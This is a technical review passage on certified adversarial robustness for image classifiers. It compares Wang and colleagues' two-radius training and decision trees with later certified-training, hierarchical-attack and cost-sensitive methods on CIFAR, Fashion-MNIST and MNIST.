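### Zeroed margins and upper bound scattering

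A class whose row of the matrix is set to zero still adds 1 to the sum inside the log, because its margin is 0 and exp(0) is 1. For the cat above, the outer loss becomes log(1 + 1 + 0.45 + 0.27), with an extra 1 for "dog", and the inner loss becomes log(1 + 0.82 + 1 + 1), with an extra 1 each for "car" and "truck".

These constants have no gradient of their own, but they weaken the gradient of every margin that counts. If k classes have zeroed margins and S is the sum of the remaining exponentials, the push on margin m_j is

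exp(−m_j) / (1 + k + S)

instead of exp(−m_j) / (1 + S). When an image fails badly, S is large and the constants hardly matter. When its margins are comfortable, S is small and the push shrinks by a factor of nearly 1 + k. On CIFAR-10, the inner loss for a truck has six zeroed margins, one for each animal, so the push can fall to about a seventh.

Upper bound scattering replaces the zeros with best-case margins, which are upper bounds on how large the ignored margins can get within the radius. Wang and colleagues say only that this lets training "maintain more gradients" and makes the bounds more precise. The explanation of the constants given here follows from their formulas, but they do not state it themselves.

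Suppose the bounds in the example are symmetric around the margin on the unaltered image. The best case for "dog" at 8/255 is then 3.2, which adds 0.04 inside the logarithm instead of 1. The best cases for "car" and "truck" at 2/255 are 4.8 and 5.3, which together add about 0.01 instead of 2.

| Treatment of the ignored classes | Push on the cat–car margin (outer loss) | Push on the cat–dog margin (inner loss) |
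|---|---|---|
| Margins set to zero | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Upper bound scattering | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Classes left out of the sum | 0.26 | 0.45 |

Scattering recovers nearly all of the lost push. Leaving the ignored classes out of the sum would be a simpler way to do the same, but Wang and colleagues report results only for zeros and for scattering.

The best-case terms also have gradients, which matter when the network already gets an image wrong. If the cat–dog margin on the unaltered image were −2.0, the best-case margin at 8/255 would be about 0.4, and its exponential term, exp(−0.4), would be about 0.67. Training would then push "cat" above "dog" at least somewhere within the radius. This should help ordinary accuracy but could make proofs slightly harder, since one way to raise a best-case margin is to widen the range of possible scores.

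### Results with a strict and a loose radius

Wang and colleagues tested the method with CROWN-IBP, a form of certified training that uses interval bounds for the inner layers and tighter linear bounds for the final scores. The network had four layers and about 337,000 parameters. On CIFAR-10, the strict radius was 8/255 and the loose radius was 2/255. Verified inter-group error is the share of test images not proven safe from misclassification into another group at the strict radius. Verified intra-group error is the share not proven safe from misclassification as another class in the same group at the loose radius.

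| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean error | Verified inter-group error (8/255) | Verified intra-group error (2/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 2/255 | 44.25% | 58.92% | 43.42% |
| Uniform, 8/255 | 57.10% | 24.60% | 46.60% |
| Two radii, zeroed margins | 51.58% | 24.89% | 45.27% |
| Two radii, upper bound scattering | 48.13% | 25.43% | 44.75% |

Training with two radii and scattering lowers the clean error by 9 percentage points compared with uniform strict training. The verified inter-group error rises by less than 1 point, and the verified intra-group error falls by almost 2. Uniform loose training lowers the clean error by another 4 points, but for more than half of the images there is no proof that the network will not confuse animals with vehicles. The two-radius network therefore recovers about 70 per cent of the accuracy gap between the two uniform networks, while keeping nearly all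 of the strict network's protection against confusion between groups.

The uniform loose network has a lower verified intra-group error (43.42 per cent) than clean error (44.25 per cent), even though a proof is harder to obtain than a correct label. This is probably because the clean error counts every mistake, while the intra-group error leaves out mistakes between groups, such as labelling a cat as a truck.

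The table also lacks the most direct measure of success, which is how many images have both of the proofs that the class-dependent guarantee requires. Wang and colleagues do not report this number, but their other figures set limits on it. For the two-radius network with scattering, at least 48.13 per cent of images miss the guarantee, because a mislabelled image cannot have both proofs. At most 25.43 + 44.75 = 70.18 per cent miss it, which would happen if no image lacked both proofs. For the uniform strict network, the share is between 57.10 and 69.92 per cent, since an image with a proof at 8/255 against every class also meets the looser requirement. The experiment shows that two radii improve ordinary accuracy at a similar verified error for each kind of mistake, but because these ranges overlap, it does not show whether more images satisfy the whole table of radii.

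It is also slightly unclear which pairs the loose criterion covers. Wang and colleagues write that they enforced no criterion where a split separates only two labels, such as automobiles and trucks. This rule fits the decision trees they tested alongside the single network. A poster on the same work by Wang, Eykholt and colleagues, *Exploiting Label Similarity to Enhance Verifiable Robust Classifiers*, illustrates the single network with a small radius between cats and dogs, which suggests that the exception did not apply to the single network. If it did, the most similar pairs would have no guarantee.

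The results on Fashion-MNIST, with radii of 0.3 and 0.1, follow the same pattern:

| Training on Fashion-MNIST | Clean error | Verified inter-group error (0.3) | Verified intra-group error (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0.1 | 15.40% | 99.98% | 23.31% |
| Uniform, 0.3 | 26.22% | 23.39% | 30.70% |
| Two radii, zeroed margins | 24.11% | 25.61% | 29.62% |
| Two radii, upper bound scattering | 20.12% | 25.10% | 28.52% |

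With scattering, the clean error is 6 points lower than with uniform strict training, a little over half of the gap between the uniform networks. The verified inter-group error rises by 1.7 points, about twice as much as on CIFAR-10. The 99.98 per cent figure means that the loose network's robustness can be proved on almost no images at three times its training radius. It does not mean that an attacker could fool the network on nearly every image.

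### Results with no criterion inside the groups

Wang and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment that required robustness only between the two groups. Within each group, the network only had to label unaltered images correctly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the small network with scattering reached a clean error of 43.66 per cent and a verified inter-group error of 25.32 per cent.

This clean error of 43.66 per cent is 13 points below that of uniform strict training, but Wang and colleagues do not report a verified intra-group error for these networks at any radius. A change far below 2/255 might therefore be enough to switch a prediction between similar classes, such as from cat to dog. The clean error doesn't measure this risk because it counts only mistakes on unaltered images, of which 9.47 points are between groups and 34.19 are within a group.

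Comparing the two experiments shows that adding the loose criterion raises the clean error from 43.66 to 48.13 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 18.82 to 20.12 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it barely changes the verified inter-group error, which rises from 25.32 to 25.43 per cent. An engineer who does not need a guarantee against confusing cats with dogs can therefore drop the loose criterion and gain another 4.5 points of accuracy, about half of what the two-radius network gains over uniform strict training.

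### Network size, scattering and repeated runs

The appendix repeats the simpler experiment with a five-layer network that has 17.2 million parameters, about 51 times as many as the small one. These are the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

| Network and training | Clean error | Clean inter-group error | Verified inter-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, uniform | 57.10% | 13.77% | 24.60% |
| Small, between groups only, zeroed margins | 48.56% | 12.13% | 24.41% |
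| Small, between groups only, scattering | 43.66% | 9.47% | 25.32% |
| Large, uniform | 57.48% | 14.82% | 27.12% |
| Large, between groups only, zeroed margins | 46.02% | 13.05% | 29.79% |
| Large, between groups only, scattering | 41.41% | 10.15% | 24.43% |

The larger network does not help uniform training at this radius, so a shortage of parameters alone does not explain the high clean error. At 2/255 it does help, lowering the clean error of uniform training from 44.25 to 38.03 per cent. Restricting the criterion to mistakes between groups lowers the clean error for both sizes, by 13 points for the small network and 16 for the large one at 8/255 with scattering. On Fashion-MNIST at 0.3, the gain is smaller for the large network, at 4.5 points compared with 7.4 for the small one. Wang and colleagues did not test the large network with both a strict and a loose radius.

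They say that scattering, together with a fine-tuning step that they used for the trees, lowers clean error by about 1 to 2 points and is not essential. For the single network, scattering often lowers it by more. In the simpler experiment, the reduction ranges from 1 point (the large network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255) to 4.9 points (the small one at 8/255), and with two radii it is 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 on Fashion-MNIST. In all four of the small network's runs with no criterion inside the groups, scattering lowered the clean error but raised the verified inter-group error by about 1 point. One would expect this if the best-case terms mainly improve ordinary accuracy, whereas stronger gradients for the worst-case margins would by themselves have lowered the verified error.

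The large network does not fit this pattern. At 8/255, scattering lowered its verified inter-group error by more than 5 points. At 2/255, the appendix lists the same two inter-group figures, 5.88 and 14.51 per cent, with and without scattering, although the clean errors differ. The repeated figures may be a copying mistake.

Wang and colleagues give one figure for each setting, with no repeated runs or error bars, so readers cannot tell how much of the differences is due to chance. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gives a rough idea of this variation, as it reports six training runs for each of its main networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the means were ±0.25 points for clean accuracy and ±0.50 for certified accuracy, the share of images with a proof. The second interval implies a standard deviation of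 about half a point between single runs. If Wang and colleagues' 2020 networks varied similarly, chance could easily explain the 0.83-point rise in verified inter-group error on CIFAR-10, but not the 9-point drop in clean error.

### The gains in the abstract

Readers who know only the abstract will have larger numbers in mind. Wang and colleagues report there that their approach improves performance on unaltered images by up to 9.63 points on Fashion-MNIST and 30.89 on CIFAR-10, and lowers the clean error by 26.32 points on CIFAR-100, a collection with a hundred classes. None of these gains comes from a single network. They are the differences between uniform training and a decision tree of several networks:

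| Collection and radius | Uniform training, clean error | Tree, clean error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | 26.22% | 16.59% | 9.63 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.10% | 26.21% | 30.89 points |
| CIFAR-100, 2/255 | 68.98% | 42.66% | 26.32 points |

In these trees, only the network at the root is robust, and networks with no robustness criterion make the finer distinctions. The single network is most comparable to the trees when it has no criterion inside the groups, and it then gains 7.40 points on Fashion-MNIST and 13.44 on CIFAR-10. With both radii, it gains 6.10 and 8.97 points. The paper has no result for the single-network method on CIFAR-100. The poster separates the two methods more clearly, listing a gain in clean accuracy of 9 points for the single network and 16 for the tree.

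### Certified training since 2020

The uniform network that Wang and colleagues used for comparison was weak even for its time. It had a clean error of 57.10 per cent and a verified error of 69.92 per cent at 8/255. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists the original CROWN-IBP paper's results as 53.71 and 66.62 per cent. A better-trained uniform network would have reduced the 9-point gain, unless the two-radius network had improved as well.

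Most newer methods mix certified training with adversarial training. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss under an attack and the loss from interval bounds. SABR computes interval bounds for a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole region within the radius, which makes the bounds tighter. Neither loss is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a slower, more exact verifier must prove robustness after training. CC-Dist, by De Palma, and AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, also train the certified network to imitate the outputs or internal features of an adversarially trained teacher network.

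For the older methods and for SABR and MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues ran an automated search over 300 training configurations per method and test setting. They kept every configuration that no other beat on both clean and certified accuracy. The table converts accuracies to errors and shows one such configuration for each method:

| Method, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Reported by | Clean error | Verified error |
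|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds alone, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 49.02% | 64.65% |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 44.89% | 66.23% |
| SABR, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 43.94% | 65.74% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 45.82% | 64.73% |
| CC-Dist, mean of six runs | De Palma | 44.82% | 64.95% |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 46.31% | 64.16% |
| SortNet | Melis and colleagues, from earlier work | 45.16% | 59.61% |

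Verified error has barely changed for standard networks, which use ReLU activations (these set negative values to zero). In *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark by Mao, Balauca and Vechev, training on interval bounds alone came within 0.2 points of SABR and MTL-IBP in certified accuracy at this radius. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. AD-CERT has the lowest verified error of the ReLU networks, but it is only about 0.3 points below the best earlier one, and a second result for the same method in the same paper is 0.24 points worse. Many of the figures are also somewhat optimistic, because researchers commonly use the test images to choose their training settings. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images, the results were almost always worse.

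Clean error has improved more. Several networks with a uniform guarantee at 8/255 now mislabel about 44 to 46 per cent of unaltered images, compared with 48.13 per cent for the two-radius network of 2020. The newer networks use a larger, seven-layer architecture, so this is not a fair comparison of the methods, but the 2020 result is no longer a good reason to give up a uniform guarantee.

The potential gain from a second radius may have grown. In 2020, the uniform networks' clean errors at 8/255 and 2/255 were 13 points apart. In the retuned SABR results, they are about 26 points apart (43.94 and 18.04 per cent). Much of the remaining clean error at 8/255 comes from requiring provable robustness. The teacher that Melis and colleagues used at this radius has a clean error of only 26.45 per cent and withstands AutoAttack on 42 per cent of images, but a verifier could not prove it robust on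 any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the two-radius experiment with these newer methods. Kaulen, De Palma, Melis and their colleagues all use a single radius for all pairs of classes and do not report verified errors between and within groups. The losses do allow a second radius. In MTL-IBP, for example, a researcher could compute each margin in the interval part at the radius for that pair of classes and leave the adversarial part unchanged.

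Among the closest later work, *Adaptive Certified Training* calculates a separate radius for each training image and reports better clean accuracy. A cat photograph that is hard to certify against "dog" then gets a small radius against "truck" too, whereas a radius for each pair of classes would keep the protection against "truck". *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) certifies one network against changes measured in several norms, also without distinguishing between pairs of classes.

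SortNet has by far the lowest verified error in the table and may be the most natural candidate for a new attempt. It is a 1-Lipschitz network, so no score can change by more than the largest change to any input value. A change of size ε can therefore reduce the margin between two classes by at most 2ε, and half of each margin on the unaltered image is a certified radius for that pair. If a cat photograph had a margin of 0.02 against "dog" and 0.08 against "truck", its certified radii would be 0.01 and 0.04, or about 2.5/255 and 10/255. A single pass through the network would be enough to check both criteria.

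## A separate network for each criterion

Wang and colleagues also tried giving each radius its own network. They arranged the networks in a neural decision tree, in which every node is a separate classifier that sorts images into two groups of classes. The clustering step determines the tree's shape, with one node to separate each pair of clusters it merged.

### From the root to the label

On CIFAR-10, a photograph of a truck first goes to the root network, which chooses between the six animals and the four vehicles. If the root picks "vehicle", a second network chooses between planes and ships on one side and cars and trucks on the other. A third network then chooses between "car" and "truck", and its answer is the label. The tree needs nine networks to distinguish ten classes, but each image passes through only a few of them, such as three for a truck. Some of the six animal classes need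 at least four, because two decisions after the root can separate only four classes.

Each network can have its own radius. Suppose a verifier proves the three decisions about the truck, from the root down, at radii of 8/255, 4/255 and 2/255. The label then stays "truck" for any change up to 2/255. Between 2/255 and 4/255 it can become "car", and between 4/255 and 8/255 it can become any vehicle but never an animal.

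Wang and colleagues require each parent to be at least as robust as its children. They give no reason, but one follows from the order of the decisions. If the root's radius were 2/255 and the second network's were 8/255, a change of 5/255 could make the root send the truck to the animal networks. The tree could then label the truck "dog", though not "plane" or "ship", because it can output those two labels only through the second network, which is robust to a change of that size.

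### Results on CIFAR-10

In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues compared a tree in which every network is robust at 8/255 with a tree in which only the root network is robust at that level. The single networks are the ones described earlier.

| Training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Clean error | Clean inter-group error | Verified inter-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, uniform | 57.10% | 13.77% | 24.60% |
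| Single network, between groups only, scattering | 43.66% | 9.47% | 25.32% |
| Tree, every node robust | 58.75% | 11.66% | 20.28% |
| Tree, only the root robust | 26.21% | 11.66% | 20.28% |

The two trees share a root, so they have the same inter-group errors. An image that the root sends to the wrong group cannot get the right label, so the root accounts for 11.66 points of the clean error in both trees. The networks below it add 47.09 points when they are robust and 14.55 when they are not. With only the root robust, the tree comes within 5 points of an ordinary network with no robustness criterion.

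A second experiment restored a loose criterion. The root kept its radius of 8/255, and the networks below it had a radius of 2/255, except those separating only two classes, which had none. This tree has a clean error of 36.79 per cent, a verified inter-group error of 20.28 per cent and a verified intra-group error of 40.26 per cent. All three are lower than those of the single network with two radii, and the clean error is also lower than the 44.25 per cent of a uniform network trained at only 2/255.

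The loose criterion raises the tree's clean error by 10.6 points, compared with 4.5 points for the single network. The tree still has no robustness guarantee between cars and trucks. Wang and colleagues define the intra-group error using the groups trained at the small radius, so the 40.26 per cent figure may leave out such pairs.

These trees also use fine-tuning, in which each node starts from the weights of an already trained network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, fine-tuning lowers the clean error of the tree with only a robust root from 28.97 to 26.21 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST at 0.3, it raises the clean error from 15.29 to 16.59 per cent but lowers the verified inter-group error from 23.99 to 21.59 per cent.

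### Why depth hurts

The method is hard to apply to CIFAR-100, where a full tree needs 99 networks and has a depth of 7. Wang and colleagues tested it only at 2/255, because even the uniform network did poorly on this dataset.

| Training on CIFAR-100 at 2/255 | Depth | Clean error | Verified inter-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, uniform | – | 68.98% | 38.72% |
| Tree, every node robust | 7 | 86.67% | 28.70% |
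| Shortened tree | 3 | 59.23% | 28.70% |
| Shortened tree | 2 | 53.94% | 28.70% |
| Shortened tree | 1 | 42.66% | 28.70% |

An image gets the right label only if every network on its path is right, so errors accumulate with depth. If each network were right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, 73 per cent of images would be labelled correctly after three decisions and 48 per cent after seven. The full CIFAR-100 tree labels 13.33 per cent of images correctly, which is roughly what seven decisions at 75 per cent each would produce. The lowest networks also have little training data. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a network that separates two classes has 1,000 to train on.

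Wang and colleagues shortened the tree by replacing each lower subtree with one classifier that has several outputs and no robustness criterion. The drop from 86.67 to 59.23 per cent therefore has two causes, fewer decisions and fewer robust decisions, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

Shortening the tree also removes guarantees. At depth 3, the robust networks can separate up to eight groups of classes. At depth 1, only the root is robust, and its guarantee covers a single split of a hundred classes into two groups. The root also sends 23.71 per cent of unaltered images to the wrong side, so the clean error could not fall below that figure even with perfect classifiers beneath it.

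### Nine networks against one

The CIFAR-10 tree's nine networks have about 3 million parameters in total, nine times as many as the single network, but this difference in size does not explain the tree's lower clean error. Wang and colleagues also tested a larger single network, over five times the size of the whole tree. With robustness required only between groups, its clean error is still 15 points higher than the tree's.

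The 31-point gain in the abstract compares models with different requirements. When the requirements are roughly the same, the results are:

| Requirement on CIFAR-10 | Single network, clean error | Tree, clean error |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 for every pair | 57.10% | 58.75% |
| 8/255 between groups, 2/255 within them | 48.13% | 36.79% |
| 8/255 between groups only | 43.66% | 26.21% |

Splitting the task among several networks helps when their robustness requirements differ, but not when all of them have to be robust at the strict radius. This is probably because looser requirements let the lower networks use details that a network trained to be provably robust at 8/255 has to ignore. A single network has to use the same internal features for both criteria.

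The tree's lower verified inter-group error may partly reflect an easier test. The root has two outputs, so one positive margin proves that the group is correct. The single network's loss compares the true class with each class in the other group. If a small change to a truck image makes "car" score highest, "cat" second and "truck" third, the predicted class is still a vehicle, but the margin between "truck" and "cat" is negative, so the proof fails. Wang and colleagues do not state whether they used these margins to compute the single network's verified inter-group error.

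They also did not test a much simpler design that pairs the robust root with one ordinary ten-class network and picks the highest-scoring class within the group the root chooses. This design would use two networks instead of nine and give the same guarantee between groups.

### What the root's guarantee covers

If a verifier proves that the root classifies a truck image as a vehicle under any change of up to 8/255, every altered version within that radius goes to the vehicle networks, which can output only vehicle labels. The tree's final label is therefore guaranteed to be a vehicle, but not necessarily "truck". In the tree where only the root is robust, a change far smaller than 8/255 could still turn "truck" into "car".

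Some ways of combining certified networks lose their guarantees. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied cascades, which try several networks in a fixed order and use the first answer that comes with a proof, in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*. Suppose the first network has no proof for an image, but the second has a proof for "truck". The cascade then reports "truck" as certified. For a slightly altered image, the first network may have a proof for "car", so the cascade reports that instead. Both networks' proofs are correct, but the cascade's certificate is wrong because it ignores the switch between networks.

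This also happens with real networks. Mangal and colleagues attacked cascades trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found adversarial examples for up to 88 per cent of the images that a cascade had classified correctly and certified. One cascade had a reported certified accuracy of 97 per cent, but its accuracy under attack was only 11 per cent. A decision tree avoids this problem because the root's proof covers the choice of the next network. It would lose this protection if an engineer sent images that had no proof at the root to a different network.

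### Attacks that aim for another group

Adversarial training can also use separate networks for coarse and fine decisions. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021) defines a hierarchical adversarial example as a correctly labelled image that, after a change within the permitted radius, gets a label from a different coarse class. For example, an altered image of a truck qualifies if the network labels it a dog, but not if the network labels it a car.

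Ordinary attacks are poor at finding such examples, because they push the image towards any wrong label and usually end up at a similar class. When an untargeted 20-step PGD attack fooled an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the wrong label belonged to the right coarse class 75.56 per cent of the time. Similarly, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* that in 71 per cent of attacks that carried over from one model to another, the wrong label was among the five classes that the model had ranked highest for the original image.

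Ma and colleagues therefore used a targeted attack, which tries each class outside the true coarse class in turn and stops at the first success. The results of the two attacks differ most for a network with no defence. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, such a network assigns 79.73 per cent of images to the right coarse class under the untargeted attack and none under the targeted one.

The HAR defence trains one network to choose the coarse class and, for each coarse class, another network to choose among its members. It trains all of them adversarially at the same radius, so it has no loose criterion. To get the probability of "truck", HAR multiplies the coarse network's probability of "vehicle" by the vehicle network's probability of "truck".

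Unlike the tree, this method can choose a label outside the category the coarse network favours, so a proof about the coarse network's choice would not protect the final label. Suppose the coarse network gives "vehicle" 0.6 and "animal" 0.4, the vehicle network gives "truck" 0.5, and the animal network gives "cat" 0.9. Multiplying the probabilities gives "truck" 0.30 and "cat" 0.36, so the label is "cat" even though the coarse network favoured "vehicle". An attacker can exploit this too. On CIFAR-100, a 20-step attack on the coarse network alone left 29.96 per cent of images safe, while a 20-step attack on the whole of HAR left 25.80 per cent.

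The table compares HAR with a single adversarially trained network at 8/255. Accuracy under attack is the share of images on which the targeted attack failed. The 25-class set is a subset of CIFAR-100, and the results for all 100 classes come from a 200-step attack on 1,000 images.

| Classes and training method | Single network, clean accuracy | HAR, clean accuracy | Single network, under targeted attack | HAR, under targeted attack |
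|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, PGD | 84.31% | 79.80% | 72.00% | 79.52% |
| 10, TRADES | 79.70% | 77.78% | 79.76% | 81.23% |
| 25, PGD | 61.96% | 57.48% | 42.20% | 52.32% |
| 25, TRADES | 59.28% | 55.44% | 48.04% | 58.96% |
| 100, PGD | 58.62% | 48.53% | 24.00% | 24.40% |
| 100, TRADES | 57.12% | 46.62% | 28.80% | 28.90% |

On the full CIFAR-100, the gains are four images and one image out of 1,000, which chance could easily explain. HAR loses about 10 points of clean accuracy there, even though its 21 networks together have four times as many parameters as the single network.

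The gain of 7.5 points on CIFAR-10 also depends heavily on which single network HAR is compared with. The one in the table has 34 layers, while each part of HAR has 10. In an appendix, Ma and colleagues gave a single 10-layer network the same kind of adversarial training, and it withstood the targeted attack on 77.44 per cent of images. HAR gains only about 2 points over that network. The results with 25 classes are the strongest evidence for separate networks. The gains there are over 10 points, although the single network again has a different architecture.

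Ma and colleagues also tried to get the same benefit from one network by adding a loss for choosing the wrong coarse class. This raised coarse accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.11 to 87.4 per cent under untargeted attacks, but accuracy fell from 77.44 to 22.34 per cent under the targeted attack. The result shows that testing with a weak attack can give a misleading picture of robustness between groups. The failure does not apply to the two-radius network of Wang and colleagues, whose guarantees rest on proofs.

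### A hierarchy can be easier to attack

Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, got a worse result from a hierarchy, although their main finding seems to favour one. They trained networks to recognise one CIFAR-10 class while merging the other classes into fewer labels. Reducing the labels from ten to six made little difference to robustness, but reducing them to four or two made the network clearly harder to fool. This may help explain why a two-way root is easier to make robust than a ten-way network.

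They then built a hierarchy from three adversarially trained networks, one to separate animals from vehicles, one to classify animals and one to classify vehicles. They attacked either the first network alone, the relevant group network alone, or the first network and then, if that failed, the group network. These simple attacks lowered the hierarchy's accuracy below that of an ordinary ten-class network. A stronger attack on all three networks together could only have lowered it further.

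The choice of first split had a large effect on overall robustness. Separating animals from vehicles is easy, and the first network was fairly robust at it. When Qian and colleagues instead separated the first five classes on the CIFAR-10 list from the last five, so that both groups contained animals and vehicles, the first network became easy to attack and overall robustness fell.

A different combination worked better. It uses ten networks, each trained to recognise one class against all the others, and takes the label of the network with the highest score. With 18-layer networks at 8/255, accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 43.2 to 44.4 per cent. An attacker has to fool one network thoroughly or at least two partly to change the label, and changes that fool one network mostly have little effect on another. In a hierarchy, one wrong decision anywhere on the path is enough to change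 the label.

These results are compatible with those of Ma and colleagues, because Qian and colleagues counted every wrong label as a failure, including a cat labelled "dog". By that measure, HAR also does worse than a single network on CIFAR-10, with 43.82 against 47.65 per cent under an untargeted attack after PGD training. The results of Qian and colleagues don't refute the decision tree either, because it deliberately gives up some protection within groups. But they suggest that a hierarchy is a poor choice for an engineer who needs the same radius for every pair of classes.

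### Hierarchies inside one network

Later work has mostly used the hierarchy to train a single model. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) uses iNaturalist-H, a dataset of wildlife photographs with 1,010 classes in an eight-level biological tree. The network first learns the broadest categories. At each later stage, every new class starts with the output weights of its parent category, and adversarial training continues on the finer labels.

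At a radius of 8/255, this raised clean accuracy from 19.65 to 23.29 per cent and accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack from 4.31 to 6.07 per cent. Mistakes under attack also became slightly less severe, falling from an average of 3.71 to 3.49 levels. Jeanneret and colleagues measure severity by how many levels up the tree one must go to find a category containing both the true and the predicted class. The improvement is consistent across the radii they tried, but a model with 6 per cent accuracy under attack is still far from usable.

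Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, apply the idea to CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. They report that versions of CLIP trained to withstand attacks on narrow classes such as "horse" remain weak against attacks on broader ones such as "equine". Their method attacks and trains the model on up to six levels of the hierarchy at once, with the same image radius at every level. The narrowest classes get a weight of 1 in the loss and the broadest get 1/6, so unlike Wang and colleagues' method, theirs does not prioritize mistakes between distant groups.

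At a perturbation limit of 1/255, Dong and colleagues' method averaged 62.14 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 44.34 per cent under a 20-step PGD attack across 15 image collections. The best earlier method in their comparison reached 61.70 and 43.88 per cent. Training on five different hierarchies for the same classes raised their results to 62.49 and 45.39 per cent. The method slightly improves both kinds of accuracy without a separate network for each group, but the results come from attacks and give no guarantee between groups.

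## Mistakes weighted by their cost

An engineer can use Zhang and Evans's cost matrix to weight each mistake by its harm while keeping one radius for all pairs of classes, instead of giving each pair its own. The entry C(i, j) is the harm done when an attacker makes the network label an image of class i as class j.

The matrix describes the costs of mistakes caused by attacks, which can differ from the costs of ordinary mistakes. In Zhang and Evans's example, a detector that flags a benign program as malicious causes some harm in everyday use, but an attacker may gain only from getting a malicious program classified as benign.

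### From costs to a training loss

Zhang and Evans build on Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's certified training method, which replaces each ReLU activation with a slightly larger convex set of possible values. This turns the search for a worst-case margin into a linear program and gives a lower bound J(x, i, j) on the margin between the true class i and a wrong class j anywhere within the radius. An image passes if J(x, i, j) is at least zero for every j with a positive cost.

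Two measures cover the images whose class has at least one costly mistake. The cost-sensitive robust error is the share of these images for which the verifier cannot rule out every costly mistake. The robust cost is the total cost of the mistakes it cannot rule out, divided by the number of images. Suppose there are two pictures of a 40 sign, and the costly mistakes are "30" (cost 1) and "stop" (cost 10). If the verifier rules out both mistakes for one picture and neither for the other, the robust error is 50 per cent and the robust cost is (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5.

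An image can pass even if the network labels it wrongly. If only mistakes between animals and vehicles have a cost, a cat image that the network labels "dog" still passes when "cat" scores higher than every vehicle class everywhere within the radius.

The training loss is

the average of L(f(x), y) over all images + α × the sum over classes i of the average, over images of class i, of log(1 + the sum over j of C(i, j) exp(−J(x, i, j))).

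The first part is the ordinary loss on unaltered images, which treats all mistakes alike. The second part applies the costs to the worst-case margins, and α sets its weight. A pair with zero cost drops out of the inner sum, so it does not add the constants that weakened the gradients when Wang and colleagues set margins to zero.

Raising the cost of other mistakes only partly shifts training away from a requirement the model can't meet. For the cat photograph in the two-radius example, equal costs at 8/255 give pushes of 0.74 against "dog", 0.07 against "car" and 0.04 against "truck". Raising the cost of both vehicles to 10 changes these to 0.38, 0.34 and 0.21, so the largest single push still goes into separating cats from dogs.

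### Digits that are easy to confuse

Zhang and Evans first trained a small network on MNIST with a uniform guarantee at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2. It mislabelled 3.39 per cent of unaltered test digits and had a verified error of 13.80 per cent. Vulnerability varied widely between pairs of digits. The verifier could not rule out "9" for 0.26 per cent of the ones, but could not rule out "4" for 10 per cent of the nines. Zhang and Evans observe that digits that look alike seem to be more vulnerable to being confused.

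They then trained a new network for each of several cost matrices. In the table, every listed mistake has a cost of 1 and all others have a cost of 0.

| Costly mistakes on MNIST | Clean error, cost-sensitive | Robust error, uniform training | Robust error, cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 read as 2 | 2.68% | 0.92% | 0.31% |
| 4 read as 9 | 3.00% | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| 8 read as any other digit | 3.37% | 22.28% | 5.75% |
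| Any other digit read as 1 | 3.29% | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| The ten most vulnerable pairs | 3.34% | 11.14% | 7.02% |
| An odd digit read as any other | 3.30% | 14.45% | 9.97% |

The gains are largest when few types of mistake have a cost. Robust error falls by 90 per cent when the only one is misreading fours as nines, two digits that look alike, but by only about 30 per cent when half of all digit pairs have a cost.

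Costs can also vary in size. A forger who alters a cheque gains more from turning a 1 into a 9 than into a 2, so in another test the cost of reading a digit as a larger one was the square of the difference between the two digits. Cost-sensitive training lowered the robust cost from 2.245 to 0.947, while the clean error rose from 3.39 to 3.47 per cent.

Ordinary cost-sensitive training, which applies the matrix only to unaltered images, does not have this effect. In a variant of the forger's task, it lowered the average cost of mistakes on unaltered digits from 0.054 to 0.016, but the robust cost stayed at 85.197. The formula gives exactly this value when the verifier cannot rule out any mistake on any test image, though some attacks may still fail.

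### Animals and vehicles

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and Evans used a radius of 2/255. The network with a uniform guarantee had a clean error of 31.80 per cent.

| Costly mistakes on CIFAR-10 | Clean error, cost-sensitive | Robust error, uniform training | Robust error, cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog labelled bird | 27.88% | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| Cat labelled plane | 28.63% | 9.30% | 2.60% |
| Dog labelled anything else | 30.69% | 57.20% | 28.90% |
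| Animal labelled vehicle | 26.65% | 16.67% | 7.42% |
| Vehicle labelled animal | 27.60% | 12.07% | 8.00% |

For the animal-to-vehicle matrix, the number of animal images without a proof falls from 1,000 to about 445 out of 6,000, and the clean error falls by 5 percentage points. But Zhang and Evans trained a separate network for each direction, while Wang and colleagues trained one network against both kinds of mistake.

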